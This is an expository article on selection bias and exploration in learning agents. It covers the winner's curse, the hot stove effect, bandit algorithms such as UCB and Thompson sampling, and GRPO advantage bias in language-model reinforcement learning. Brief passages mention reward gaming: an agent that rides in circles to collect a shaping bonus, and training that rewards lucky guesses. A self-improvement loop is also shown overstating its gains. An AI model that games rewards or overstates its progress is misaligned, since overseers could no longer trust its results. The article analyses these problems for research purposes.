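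Suppose the agent tries the earlier two actions, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, ten times each. If it uses all the trials both to choose and to evaluate, the higher observed rate averages 0.62, which is 0.02 above the true best rate. If it chooses with five trials of each action and evaluates with the other five, it picks the better action 73% of the time and its estimate of the best rate averages 0.55, which is 0.05 too low. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that any way of splitting the trials can turn an overestimate into an underestimate, and cites earlier proofs that no method is unbiased for every set of options. He gives an example from other researchers, who tuned a classifier whose true error rate was 50%. The best result found during tuning gave an estimate of 41.7%, while a split-sample method gave 54.2%.

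Double Q-learning keeps two tables of values and updates them from separate experiences. It uses one table to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. In roulette it approached the true values much faster than Q-learning. In a small maze with random rewards, van Hasselt found that it earned much more than Q-learning, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate for the best first move was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's. An agent can choose well with inaccurate values as long as it ranks the actions correctly. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) keeps several estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest. The designer can adjust the bias by changing the number of estimates.

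Splitting the data doesn't correct the error when a model makes the same mistake on both halves. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts that the treatment it rates highest will achieve at least three quarters of the best possible outcome, but the true outcome is zero. The model is accurate on past data, but choosing its top-rated treatment leads to cases where it predicts badly. Testing the chosen treatment would reveal the error.

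### Language models that select their own improvements

Selection bias is large in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores better. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen language models write four new versions of their instructions at a time. The program scored each version on a fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 questions in the set, the reported score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the final version's accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

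Some of the reported gains were not real. In one experiment, a newer Qwen model started from instructions that already worked well and used 16 questions to choose among instructions. The reported gains were 12.5 points for classifying general questions and 14.1 points for classifying banking queries. On the other 600 questions, accuracy fell by 2.2 points in the first task and did not change in the second.

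Hu and Tang also tried splitting the selection questions, so that the program chose a version on one half and kept it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 questions, the final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than without the split, a difference small enough to be chance. Scoring the original and current versions on 64 questions never used for selection was more useful, as a way to measure progress. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as a typical gain.

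### Average costs can be harder to estimate

One trial out of five can change a success rate by at most 0.2, but it can change an average cost by any amount. Suppose the cost is time, and an action takes 1 minute in 95% of attempts but gets stuck for 61 minutes in the rest. Its true average is 4 minutes. There is a 77% chance that it never gets stuck in five trials, in which case the agent estimates 1 minute. If it gets stuck once, the estimate is 13 minutes. Five trials can't give an estimate near 4. The agent would need nearly 700 trials to bring the standard error down to half a minute.

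Choosing the action with the highest PG − C makes this worse, because it favors actions whose cost the agent has underestimated. If ten actions all have this pattern of costs and the agent tries each five times, at least one will almost certainly never get stuck in those trials and will seem to take 1 minute.

A time limit makes the average time per attempt easier to estimate. If the agent stops every attempt after 5 minutes, the average falls to 1.2 minutes, and its standard error after five trials falls from about 5.8 minutes to 0.4. The agent loses any successes that would have come after the limit, which lowers the success rate P by at most 0.05.

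## Why do some errors persist, and which exploration rules correct them?

An error caused by having few trials of an action shrinks only if the agent keeps trying that action. A greedy agent keeps taking an action it overrates, so new results bring the estimate down, but it passes over an action it underrates, so that estimate stays too low. In the earlier example, a greedy agent that has seen B succeed only twice in five trials takes A from then on and never finds out that B is better.

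The same thing happens with estimates of cost. If the action in the earlier example, which usually takes 1 minute, gets stuck for 61 minutes on the first attempt, the agent may never take it again. If the first attempts go smoothly, the agent underestimates the cost, keeps taking the action, and eventually runs into a delay.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on any stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March argue that people and organizations can seem afraid of risk or change simply because they repeat what has worked. An action with highly variable results is more likely to begin with a bad run, and a new action may go badly until the agent has practiced it. Learning more slowly or less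 precisely weakens the effect, but it also keeps the agent longer on actions that really are bad.

The effect can occur even when the agent doesn't drop an action completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner who samples an action twice, then samples it ten more times if the average payoff is positive but only once more if it is negative. The payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across many such learners, the final estimate averages −0.14, and 59% of the estimates are below zero. The estimates are too low on average because ten more payoffs pull an initial average of 1 down to 1/6 on average, while one more payoff pulls an initial average of −1 up only to −2/3 on average. The average error is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so it is larger for riskier actions.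 It disappears as samples accumulate, and it would not arise if the learner fixed the number of samples in advance.

Denrell shows that Bayesian learners who start from a correct prior make estimates that are right on average across all the actions they might meet, but that most of them still underestimate their action. In one simulation, half of the actions had a true average below zero, but 58% of the learners believed that theirs did. The learners with positive beliefs had taken larger samples, so their estimates had moved further from the prior, and these higher estimates offset the low ones in the average.

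### What people do when they learn from experience

*Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice* (Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin, 2007) reports a temporary preference for the safe option that fits the hot stove effect. In the experiment, 20 people chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 11 points, and the other paid 21 or 1 with equal probability, for the same average. People saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. At first they chose the safe button about half the time. By around trial 50 they chose it more than 60% of the time, and then they drifted back toward 50%.

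An ACT-R model with no built-in dislike of risk reproduced this pattern. It stores each choice with its payoff and uses these records to predict what a button will pay, giving more weight to frequent and recent ones. After a run of 1s, it predicts less than 11 for the risky button and mostly presses the safe one, so it rarely gets the higher payoffs that would raise its prediction. As the model stores more payoffs, a short run of low ones changes the prediction less.

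In two other groups, one button was better by a point on average. People chose the better button in 61% of the second hundred trials when it was the safe one, and in 50% when it was the risky one, which also fits the hot stove effect. However, that effect should fade with practice, and people in the group where the risky button was better chose it less often as the 400 trials went on. Lebiere and colleagues also paid everyone a flat fee, so people had little reason to search for the better button.

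People also make lasting errors when they can sample both options freely before choosing. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between two options. Half of the students read the payoffs and their probabilities. The other half pressed two buttons to sample payoffs as often as they liked, then made one choice for real money. In one problem, a gamble paid 32 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2, while the alternative always paid 3. Of those who read the description, 48% chose the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled. The typical student drew from the gamble only seven times, and 18 of the 25 who sampled it never saw the 32.

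Rare failures had too little influence as well. When the choice was between 3 points for certain and 4 points with probability 0.8, 88% of the students who sampled took the gamble, compared with 36% of those who read the description. Across the six problems, 78% of the students who sampled saw the rare event less often than its probability would predict. Small samples make this likely. If an event has a probability of 0.1, a person who draws 20 times should see it twice on average, but has a 39% chance of seeing it once or never and a 32% chance of seeing it three or more times.

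The students could return to either button whenever they wanted, so they could misjudge an option without avoiding it. They stopped sampling too early, after a median of 15 draws. They also seem to have relied most on later draws, since the average payoffs in the second half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Fox and Hadar later argued that sampling error alone could explain the results. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The disagreement affects how to correct the error, because more draws would fix a small sample but not a habit of discounting older results.

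### How often a greedy agent drops the better action

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between a familiar action, which it knows succeeds 50% of the time, and a new one that costs the same but succeeds 70% of the time. The agent starts with a uniform prior and estimates the new action's success rate by Laplace's rule, so its first estimate is 0.5. It chooses the new action when the two are tied. As soon as failures outnumber successes, the estimate drops below 0.5 and the agent switches to the familiar action. It never switches back, because it gets no more evidence about the new one.

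Let q be the probability that this ever happens. The first trial fails with probability 0.3, and the agent switches at once. If the first trial succeeds, failures must first catch up with successes and then move ahead by one. Each of these steps has probability q, so

q = 0.3 + 0.7q²

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. The smaller one applies because successes are more common than failures, so the agent has a 43% chance of abandoning the better action forever. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler starts with one dollar and makes one-dollar bets for as long as the money lasts. For any success rate P above 0.5, the probability of abandoning the better action forever is (1 − P)/P.

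Most of these mistakes happen early. The agent drops the new action after the first trial in 30% of cases and within five trials in 39%. If it is still taking the new action after five trials, it has only a 6% chance of ever dropping it.

If the new action instead succeeds only 30% of the time, the agent is certain to drop it, after 2.5 trials on average. Each trial yields an average of 0.2 fewer successes than the familiar action would, so the agent loses about half a success in total. But when it wrongly drops an action that succeeds 70% of the time, it loses an average of 0.2 successes on every later choice.

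The agent makes this mistake even if its prior is accurate. If the true success rates of new actions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, half of the new actions are worse than the familiar one. But the greedy agent drops 69% of all new actions, and 28% of those it drops are better than the familiar one.

Trying each action several times before choosing greedily helps, but less than one might expect when both success rates are unknown. The better action may start with a slightly low average, and the worse action's average may never fall below it, so the agent keeps choosing the worse one. Slivkins gives a lower limit on the chance of this that is proportional to the gap between the two success rates. This limit can hold only when the first trials are too few to separate the actions reliably. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) describes its proofs as the first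 general results on the failure of greedy choice, which researchers had long taken for granted from simple special cases.

### Adding randomness

The simplest remedy is to pick an action at random in a fixed share of choices. If an agent with two actions does this 10% of the time, it retries a dropped action about once in 20 choices. It also keeps taking the worse action at that rate after it has learned which one is better. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, objects that such an agent is as likely to experiment with a hopeless action as with a promising one.

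Softmax favors actions with higher estimated success, but it doesn't account for how much evidence supports each estimate. With estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 and a temperature of 0.2, the agent picks the first action 73% of the time, whether it has tried each action five times or 5,000 times. After five trials each, the difference could easily be luck, so it makes sense to keep trying both. After 5,000 trials each, the standard error of the difference is only 0.01, yet the agent still picks the worse action 27% of the time.

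*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) shows that steadily lowering the temperature as the agent learns does not work well in general. If the temperature falls too slowly, the agent takes the worse action too often, even when its estimates are exactly right. If it falls too fast, the agent can abandon the better action forever.

Their example of cooling too fast also has a better action that fails at first and an alternative worth exactly 0.5. Suppose the temperature in round t is 1/(4 ln t), the better action fails in round 1, and the agent estimates that action's value by its raw success rate, which is 0 after the failure. Softmax then retries it in round t with probability 1/(1 + t²), which is 20% in round 2, 10% in round 3 and 1% in round 10. These chances shrink so quickly that the agent has a 54% chance of never trying the action again.

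Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that softmax can do well if the temperature stays constant at first and falls only later, but the designer has to know the gap in average reward between the actions and the total number of rounds to set the length of the first stage. For two actions with a gap of 0.2 and a run of 1,000 rounds, their formula gives a first stage of about 15,000 rounds, which is longer than the run itself.

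Softmax is equivalent to adding a random number, or noise, to each action's estimate and taking the action with the highest total. The noise is drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Ordinary softmax uses the same amount of noise for every action, set by the temperature. In their better solution, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead multiply each action's noise by C/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried that action and C is a constant.

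For two actions with equal numbers of trials, this amounts to softmax with a temperature of C/√n. With C = 0.5, which suits rewards of 0 or 1, and estimates of 0.6 and 0.4, the agent chooses the action with the higher estimate 71% of the time after five trials of each. With the same estimates after 5,000 trials of each, it chooses the other action less than once in a trillion choices. The noise stays large for an action the agent has neglected, so the agent may still try it again. Ordinary softmax is still the basis of many reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *MaxInfoRL* (2024).

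### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

UCB1, an algorithm that Auer and colleagues published in 2002, adds a bonus instead of noise. The agent first tries each action once. In each later round t, it takes the action with the highest value of

sᵢ/nᵢ + √(2 ln t / nᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of successes in nᵢ trials of action i. The first term is the observed success rate. The second is the bonus, which shrinks each time the agent tries the action and grows slowly while it does other things. If the agent neglects an action for long enough, the bonus makes that action the highest again. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, because the sum is close to the highest success rate that the record makes plausible.

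In the earlier example, the familiar action needs no bonus because the agent knows its success rate. If the new action fails in round 1, its value in round 2 is 0 + √(2 ln 2) = 1.18, which is above the familiar action's 0.5, so the agent tries the new action again. But under UCB1, an agent can take many trials to abandon a bad action. If the new action never works, the agent takes it 27 times in a row before first choosing the familiar one, and 56 times in total in the first 1,000 rounds.

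A smaller bonus would waste fewer trials, but its confidence level can't stay fixed, as the greedy agent shows. If the agent starts with two extra imaginary successes for the new action, it gives up only when real failures outnumber real successes by three. The chance of wrongly dropping an action that succeeds 70% of the time falls from 43% to (3/7)³, or 8%. If the action succeeds only 30% of the time, the agent now wastes an average of 7.5 trials on it instead of 2.5. Each further imaginary success multiplies the chance of a permanent mistake by 3/7, but never brings it to zero. A permanent mistake loses more successes in a longer run, so the agent should start with more imaginary ones.

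Banihashem and colleagues prove a similar result for a series of customers who choose between two products after reading all earlier reviews. If each customer is optimistic by a fixed amount, the chance of a lasting mistake falls exponentially with that amount but stays above zero. Pessimistic customers make lasting mistakes about as often as neutral ones. Even a small share of optimistic customers helps a great deal, because everyone else can read their reviews.

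### Choosing by the chance of being best

Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, uses the whole probability distribution over each action's success rate. In each round, the agent draws one random value from each action's distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. Its chance of taking an action therefore equals the probability that the action is the best, given the evidence so far.

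In the same example, the agent starts from a uniform prior and sees the new action fail once. The updated distribution gives a 25% chance that the new action's success rate is above 0.5, so the agent retries it 25% of the time. This falls to 12.5% after two failures in a row and 6.25% after three. The agent never stops trying the action, but on average it waits longer after each failure. If the action never works, the agent tries it about nine times in the first 1,000 rounds, compared with 56 for UCB1.

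Thompson sampling also avoids the defect of softmax. It takes the new action 34% of the time after two successes in five trials, but practically never after 2,000 successes in 5,000 trials. However, it sometimes passes over an action that looks good. When the new action has succeeded once and never failed, the agent still takes the familiar action a quarter of the time.

### What the guarantees promise

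Researchers compare these algorithms by their regret, which is the total reward an agent expects to lose by not always taking the best action. Here T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap in expected reward between the best action and the next best. A greedy agent's regret grows in proportion to T, because the agent can settle permanently on a worse action and lose reward in every round. UCB1's regret grows in proportion to (log T)/Δ. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that this rate is about the best any algorithm can achieve if it has to work across many problems. Regret for the softmax variant by Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues grows slightly faster, as (log T)²/Δ.

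These results describe long runs. The table shows the average number of successes lost in the example, in which the familiar action has a success rate of 0.5 and the new action has a rate of either 0.7 or 0.3.

| Choices | Greedy, new action at 0.7 | Greedy, new action at 0.3 | UCB1, new action at 0.7 | UCB1, new action at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 0.5 | about 0 | about 69 |
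| 10,000 | 857 | 0.5 | about 0 | about 92 |

If the two rates are equally likely, the greedy agent loses about half as much as UCB1 over ten choices. UCB1 loses slightly less than the greedy agent over 1,000 choices, and only about a tenth as much over 10,000. In the first ten rounds, UCB1 takes the new action every time, whatever the results.

The formal limits are even less useful for short runs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's regret stays below 200σ√(KT) log K, where K is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds and σ measures how much rewards vary. With two pass-or-fail actions and ten rounds, the limit is about 310 lost successes, although the agent cannot lose more than ten. The limit is uninformative until about 9,600 rounds. The algorithm may do far better than its limit, but the proof does not guarantee this.

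An agent that knows how many choices remain can work out the best plan by reasoning backward from the last choice. For the agent with a uniform prior, retrying the new action after one failure is worthwhile only if at least 11 choices remain. In a run of ten, an agent that fails on the first trial should therefore drop the new action for good. It will sometimes drop a better action, but with only nine choices left, the expected loss from retrying is larger than the expected gain.

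A series of short runs can turn these sensible decisions into a lasting error. Suppose people take turns, make ten choices each, and see everyone's earlier results. If the first person's first trial of the new action fails, that person drops it. The next person has the same evidence and also only ten choices, too few to justify trying it again, and so does everyone after that. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) proves that such failures can happen for any fixed number of choices per person. Its model includes a small cost for each attempt and the option to skip. The result holds whether people care about their total reward, their best result or their worst. One of the paper's examples is people who try several prompts on an AI system and share what worked, each exploring only as much as their own task justifies.

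### When greedy choice is enough

Greedy choice can work well if the agent gets varied evidence without seeking it. For example, when a news site uses information about each visitor to choose headlines, a headline with a low average may still look best for some visitors. The site then shows it to them and keeps collecting data on it. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs that greedy choice is nearly optimal when situations vary enough and rewards depend linearly on the features of the situation.

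A large supply of good actions also helps, because dropping one of them does little harm. Suppose an agent drops each new action as soon as its failures outnumber its successes, then tries another. If true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent will try about three actions before it finds one it keeps forever, which will succeed 81% of the time on average. With a stricter standard, the agent would end up with a better action. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) gives limits on regret for a greedy method of this kind. In the most favorable case, regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T once the number of actions exceeds √T, or about 100 actions for 10,000 rounds.

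Knowing how the actions relate to one another can also prevent a permanent mistake. If an agent knows that some action succeeds 90% of the time, it won't settle for one that succeeds 50% of the time. But such knowledge doesn't help if the agent's favorite action gives the same results that the agent would expect from the best action. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) calls such an action a decoy. Once misleading early results lead the agent to the decoy, all later results are consistent with its mistaken belief that the decoy is best.

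*Greedy Is Enough* (Majumdar, 2026) considers language-model agents that can choose among thousands of tools. It describes each situation by d numbers, and the reward for using a tool is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. Only k of the M tools affect the reward. The method searches a record of past tool use for the tool that best explains the rewards, estimates that tool's effect and subtracts it from the rewards, then repeats the search k times. Majumdar proves that this identifies exactly those k tools with high probability, using on the order of kd log M trials. Going from a thousand tools to a million would only double that number.

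The proof requires that the relevant tools have effects large enough to stand out from the noise, that irrelevant tools do not produce similar patterns, and that the record contains enough trials of every relevant tool, on the order of d log M each. "Greedy" therefore describes how the method picks tools from existing data, not how the agent acts while collecting it. An agent that dropped a useful tool after one failure would not have enough trials of it. Majumdar also proves that no method can reliably detect the effect of a tool that the agent has tried too few times.

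The total is small only if most trials already involve relevant tools. An agent that doesn't know which tools matter and tries all of them equally often needs about M/k times as many trials. Majumdar shows that finding a single useful tool among M takes on the order of M/Δ² trials, where Δ is the tool's effect. For 10,000 tools and an effect of 0.2, that is on the order of 250,000 trials. This example is as sparse as possible, since only one tool matters, although Majumdar attributes the large number of trials to a lack of sparsity, meaning that too many tools might matter. To need fewer trials, the agent must have some other guide to which tools are worth trying, such as their descriptions or a developer's shortlist.

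## What changes when the only reward comes at the end of a long task?

Suppose a language model gets a pass-or-fail reward only at the end of a 40-step task. If every step has to be right and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will pass in about 1.5% of attempts (0.9^40). A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took, and at this success rate it carries about 0.11 bits on average.

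Credit assignment is also hard, because a failed attempt at this task still contains about 36 correct steps on average. A success is more informative, because it shows that all 40 steps were right. But in most real tasks, an attempt can succeed despite mistakes and wasted steps, and the reward then reinforces those too.

### Two older answers

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed reward shaping, in which a designer adds small rewards for progress. A careless bonus can distract the agent from the task. One earlier program earned a bonus for cycling toward a goal, with no penalty for cycling away from it, and learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the best policy stays the same if the bonus for each step has the form

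γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is the designer's score for how promising a situation is. For a coding agent, Φ could be the number of tests that pass. Without discounting, fixing a test then earns 1 and breaking it again costs 1, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. The designer still needs a way to measure partial progress.

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead lets an agent learn from its failures. If a robot arm pushes a puck to the wrong place, the agent stores the attempt a second time as if that place had been the goal, which gives it a successful example of pushing a puck there. This works when many goals are useful and the policy takes the goal as an input. It is harder to apply to math problems, because a wrong answer to one problem is rarely the right answer to another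 useful one.

### Comparing several attempts at the same task

Most current RLVR systems sample several attempts at one task and compare them. The standard method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each task, the model produces a group of G rollouts, and a checker gives each one a reward r of 1 or 0. The group's average reward, r̄, serves as the baseline, meaning the result that the model could expect on this task. The advantage of rollout i is

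Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight rollouts succeed, the baseline is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25/0.43 = −0.58. Training makes rollouts with positive advantages more likely and rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

An older method, PPO, trains a second neural network to predict the reward. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that this network is often about as large as the model itself, so GRPO saves a lot of computation by using the group average instead. But GRPO doesn't solve credit assignment. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it belongs to the key step or to a detour.

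If all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a success rate of 0.1 and eight rollouts, 43% of groups contain no success. The other groups have at least one, so their baseline averages 0.176 instead of 0.1.

### A biased advantage

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examine this error in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*. They consider only groups with both successes and failures, and compare each advantage, before division by σ, with the advantage computed from the true success rate p. They prove that, on average, the advantages are too low when p is below 0.5, too high when p is above 0.5, and correct when p is exactly 0.5.

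With a success rate of p = 0.1 and groups of G = 8 rollouts, a correct rollout should have an advantage of 0.9 but is estimated at 0.79 on average, and a wrong one should have −0.1 but is estimated at −0.17. The average error is 0.076, falling to 0.023 with 16 rollouts per group and 0.004 with 32.

Yang and colleagues also calculate how often this error occurs in groups of two to eight rollouts, with success rates (p) spread evenly over a range. Among groups with both successes and failures, the advantages are too low in more than 63% when p is below 0.5 and in more than 78% when p is below 0.25. When p is below 0.125, they are always too low, because even one success in eight puts the baseline at 0.125. For easy tasks, the advantages are too high at the same rates when p is above 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, respectively.

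Their correction, HA-DW, keeps a running estimate of the model's overall success rate. If a group does worse than this estimate, HA-DW increases the advantages of its correct rollouts and shrinks those of its wrong ones. If the group does better, HA-DW does the opposite. Suppose the running estimate is 0.5 and one rollout in eight succeeds. Apart from a scaling constant, HA-DW then multiplies the correct rollout's advantage by e^0.375 = 1.45 and the others by e^−0.375 = 0.69.

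HA-DW raised average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7% for Qwen3-4B, from 49.6% to 52.5% for Qwen3-8B, and from 25.7% to 27.1% for a small Llama model. On the hardest problems in one benchmark, Qwen3-4B gained 3.4 points, while its results on easier problems were about the same. Qwen3-4B still reached 47.8% when a fixed value of 0.5 replaced the running estimate, so most of its gain didn't depend on tracking the model's progress.

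### Does the error point training in the wrong direction?

An update can be unbiased even when the advantages are biased. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the baseline is right on average if the groups without contrast are included. The zero updates from those groups belong in the average.

Let sᵢ be the direction in which the model's weights must move to make rollout i more likely. The true gradient g, the direction that raises the success rate fastest, is the average of r × s over all rollouts the model might produce. Without the division by σ, one group's update is the average of (rᵢ − r̄)sᵢ over its G rollouts.

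The directions s average to zero, because the model can't make every rollout more likely at once. The rollouts are also independent, so the product of one rollout's reward and another's direction averages to zero as well. The baseline r̄ includes rollout i's own reward with a weight of 1/G, and only that part affects the average:

E[(rᵢ − r̄)sᵢ] = g − g/G = ((G − 1)/G) g

With eight rollouts, the average update is therefore 7/8 of the true gradient and points in the same direction. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives the same factor from leave-one-out, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and whose average update equals the true gradient. The factor is the same for every task, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it, as *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) points out.

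This whole average comes from the groups with contrast. At p = 0.1 they make up 57% of groups, so their average update is 0.875/0.57 = 1.54 times the true gradient, still in the right direction. The errors in the advantages make GRPO push too weakly toward the correct rollouts and too strongly away from the wrong ones, but they don't change that direction because, on average, both pushes move the model the same way.

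The same reasoning covers any rule that sets advantages only from the group's pass-or-fail results. If correct rollouts get positive advantages and wrong ones get negative advantages, the average update for a single task points in the true direction. The rule can change only how noisy the updates are and how far the model moves on one task compared with another. HA-DW is such a rule. In the example above, if the task's true success rate is 1/8, HA-DW makes the average update from such a group 1.36 times as large, and it does the same for a group with seven successes in eight when the true rate is 7/8. Giving more weight to very hard and very easy tasks may well be useful, but it doesn't correct the direction of the average update, which was already right.

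### What noise, normalization and clipping still do

A single update can be far from the average update. At p = 0.1 and G = 8, the standard error of the baseline is 0.11, which is larger than p. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) splits the update's mean squared error into one part from sampling few rollouts per task and another from sampling few tasks. Adding tasks to each batch reduces both parts, while adding rollouts per task reduces only the first.

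Leave-one-out removes the factor of 7/8 but not this noise. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, leave-one-out should make only a modest difference. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) shows that even this difference disappears after the division by σ, because normalized leave-one-out advantages are identical to GRPO's.

This division, called normalization, changes how much each task counts. The standard deviation is small when nearly all of a task's rollouts get the same result, so dividing by it enlarges that task's update. With eight rollouts, normalization raises the weight of a task with a success rate of 0.1 or 0.9 by about 25% relative to a task with a rate of 0.5. Yang and colleagues prove that normalization also leaves the individual advantages biased.

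The original GRPO also divides each rollout's update by its length. This can change the direction, because the weight then depends on the answer's length as well as on whether it passed. Each token in a failed 2,000-token answer gets half the penalty of a token in a failed 1,000-token answer. *What Broke & Why* recommends Dr. GRPO, a variant that changes the normalization, if answers keep getting longer in training.

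Clipping matters when developers make several updates from the same rollouts. After the first update, the rollouts come from an older version of the model, so the calculation above no longer holds exactly. GRPO's clipping stops reinforcing a token once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.5 can then rise to about 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012. DAPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, raises the upper limit so that the probabilities of rare choices can grow faster.

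### Rare successes and lucky guesses

After normalization, a correct rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. One success among 16 rollouts therefore has an advantage of √15 = 3.87, while each success in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) note in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that clipping doesn't limit the advantage, because it restricts only the change in probability. The group with one success still has less total effect on the update than the evenly split group, because its success contributes 3.87 and the other group's eight successes contribute 8 in total.

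Wang and colleagues argue that the large factor is harmful when the lone success was a guess. Suppose a model works out the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise picks at random. It answers correctly 32.5% of the time, and 69% of its correct answers are lucky guesses. A lucky guess gets the same advantage as a sound derivation in the same group.

In this example, the average update makes guessing less likely, because guesses succeed 25% of the time, below the model's average of 32.5%. Training may still teach the model to pick option C on this question. If the model's attempts to reason succeeded less than 25% of the time, training would favor guessing, because guessing would earn more reward. The underlying problem is that a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model guessed or reasoned. A larger advantage makes a single lucky result change the model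 more.

Guessing can also succeed on questions without listed options. Wang and colleagues classify 56% of the problems in a standard math training set as having a limited range of answers, such as small whole numbers. A model that always answered "2" would get 2.7% of the set right. They also report that guessing at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6%, but that figure is the share of problems whose answer is one of those ten. A random guess among the ten would score about 2%. Guessing therefore succeeds much less often on this set than on multiple-choice tests.

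An agent that searches the web can reach a correct answer by many routes. An attempt that finds the answer after one search gets the same advantage as one that makes three pointless searches first. This weakness also matters for how tool use grows during training.

Wang and colleagues propose SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout the same advantage, c, and sets the penalty for wrong rollouts so that the positive and negative advantages add up to zero. With one success in 16 rollouts, the success gets c and each failure gets −c/15. On eight math benchmarks, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 36.6% with SignBalance, 34.2% with GRPO and 36.3% with DAPO. A model with 3 billion parameters scored 43.8% with SignBalance and 42.8% with GRPO.

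The smaller model's largest gain was on a set of SAT questions, where its score rose from 65.6% to 71.9%. All the scores on that set are multiples of 1/64, so the gain may be only four questions. On MATH-500, a harder set with open answers, the score fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. In tests with search agents, SignBalance averaged 37.8% over six benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for an earlier GRPO-trained agent. StepSearch, which adds rewards for individual steps much as reward shaping does, scored 19.5% on one of the six, compared with 17.5% for SignBalance.

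### Spending rollouts where results vary

DAPO discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and samples new tasks until the batch is full. At a success rate of 0.1, it needs about 14 rollouts on average to get a usable group of eight. Without normalization, this filtering doesn't change the balance between tasks, because groups from hard tasks pass the filter less often but their average update when they pass is larger by the same proportion.

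DAPO's advantage over GRPO varies between studies. In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with both methods and measured an average math accuracy of 45.1% for DAPO and 39.9% for GRPO. Yang and colleagues started from the same model but used different training data and benchmarks, and got 46.8% for DAPO and 46.5% for GRPO. Besides discarding groups, DAPO changes the clipping and the averaging over tokens, so neither comparison isolates the effect of discarding groups.

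In *sGPO*, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) try to avoid generating useless groups. Before training, the model attempts every task eight times. The method removes tasks the model solves more than 75% of the time and keeps only a tenth of those it never solves. For the rest, it chooses a group size of two, four or eight, close to 1/p, where p is the model's estimated success rate on the task, so that each group should contain about one success. The model then trains on the easier tasks first.

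Sudalairaj and colleagues choose this group size because a lone success then has the largest normalized advantage. This is a weak reason, because a larger advantage doesn't carry more information. The rule also produces many groups in which every rollout has the same outcome. At p = 1/8 with eight rollouts, 34% of groups contain no success, and at p = 1/2 with two rollouts, half of the groups are all successes or all failures. The initial estimates of p are also unreliable, since a task with a success rate of 0.1 has a 43% chance of failing all eight attempts and looking unsolvable.

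Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with sGPO still took only 8.9 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of calculations), including the initial attempts, compared with 22.3 for DAPO. The scores on five math competitions average 13.8% for sGPO and 12.9% for DAPO, although the paper's table lists the averages as 15.8% and 14.9%. Sudalairaj and colleagues attribute 69% of the reduction in training computation to removing tasks and 31% to using smaller groups.

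Removing all the tasks the model had never solved lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, from 31.0% to 28.3%, so some of them were worth keeping. Measuring the success rates again after one pass through the data also made the second pass worse. It reached about 25% with the new estimates, compared with 32% with the old ones. Sudalairaj and colleagues suggest that the new estimates concentrated training on tasks that were too hard.

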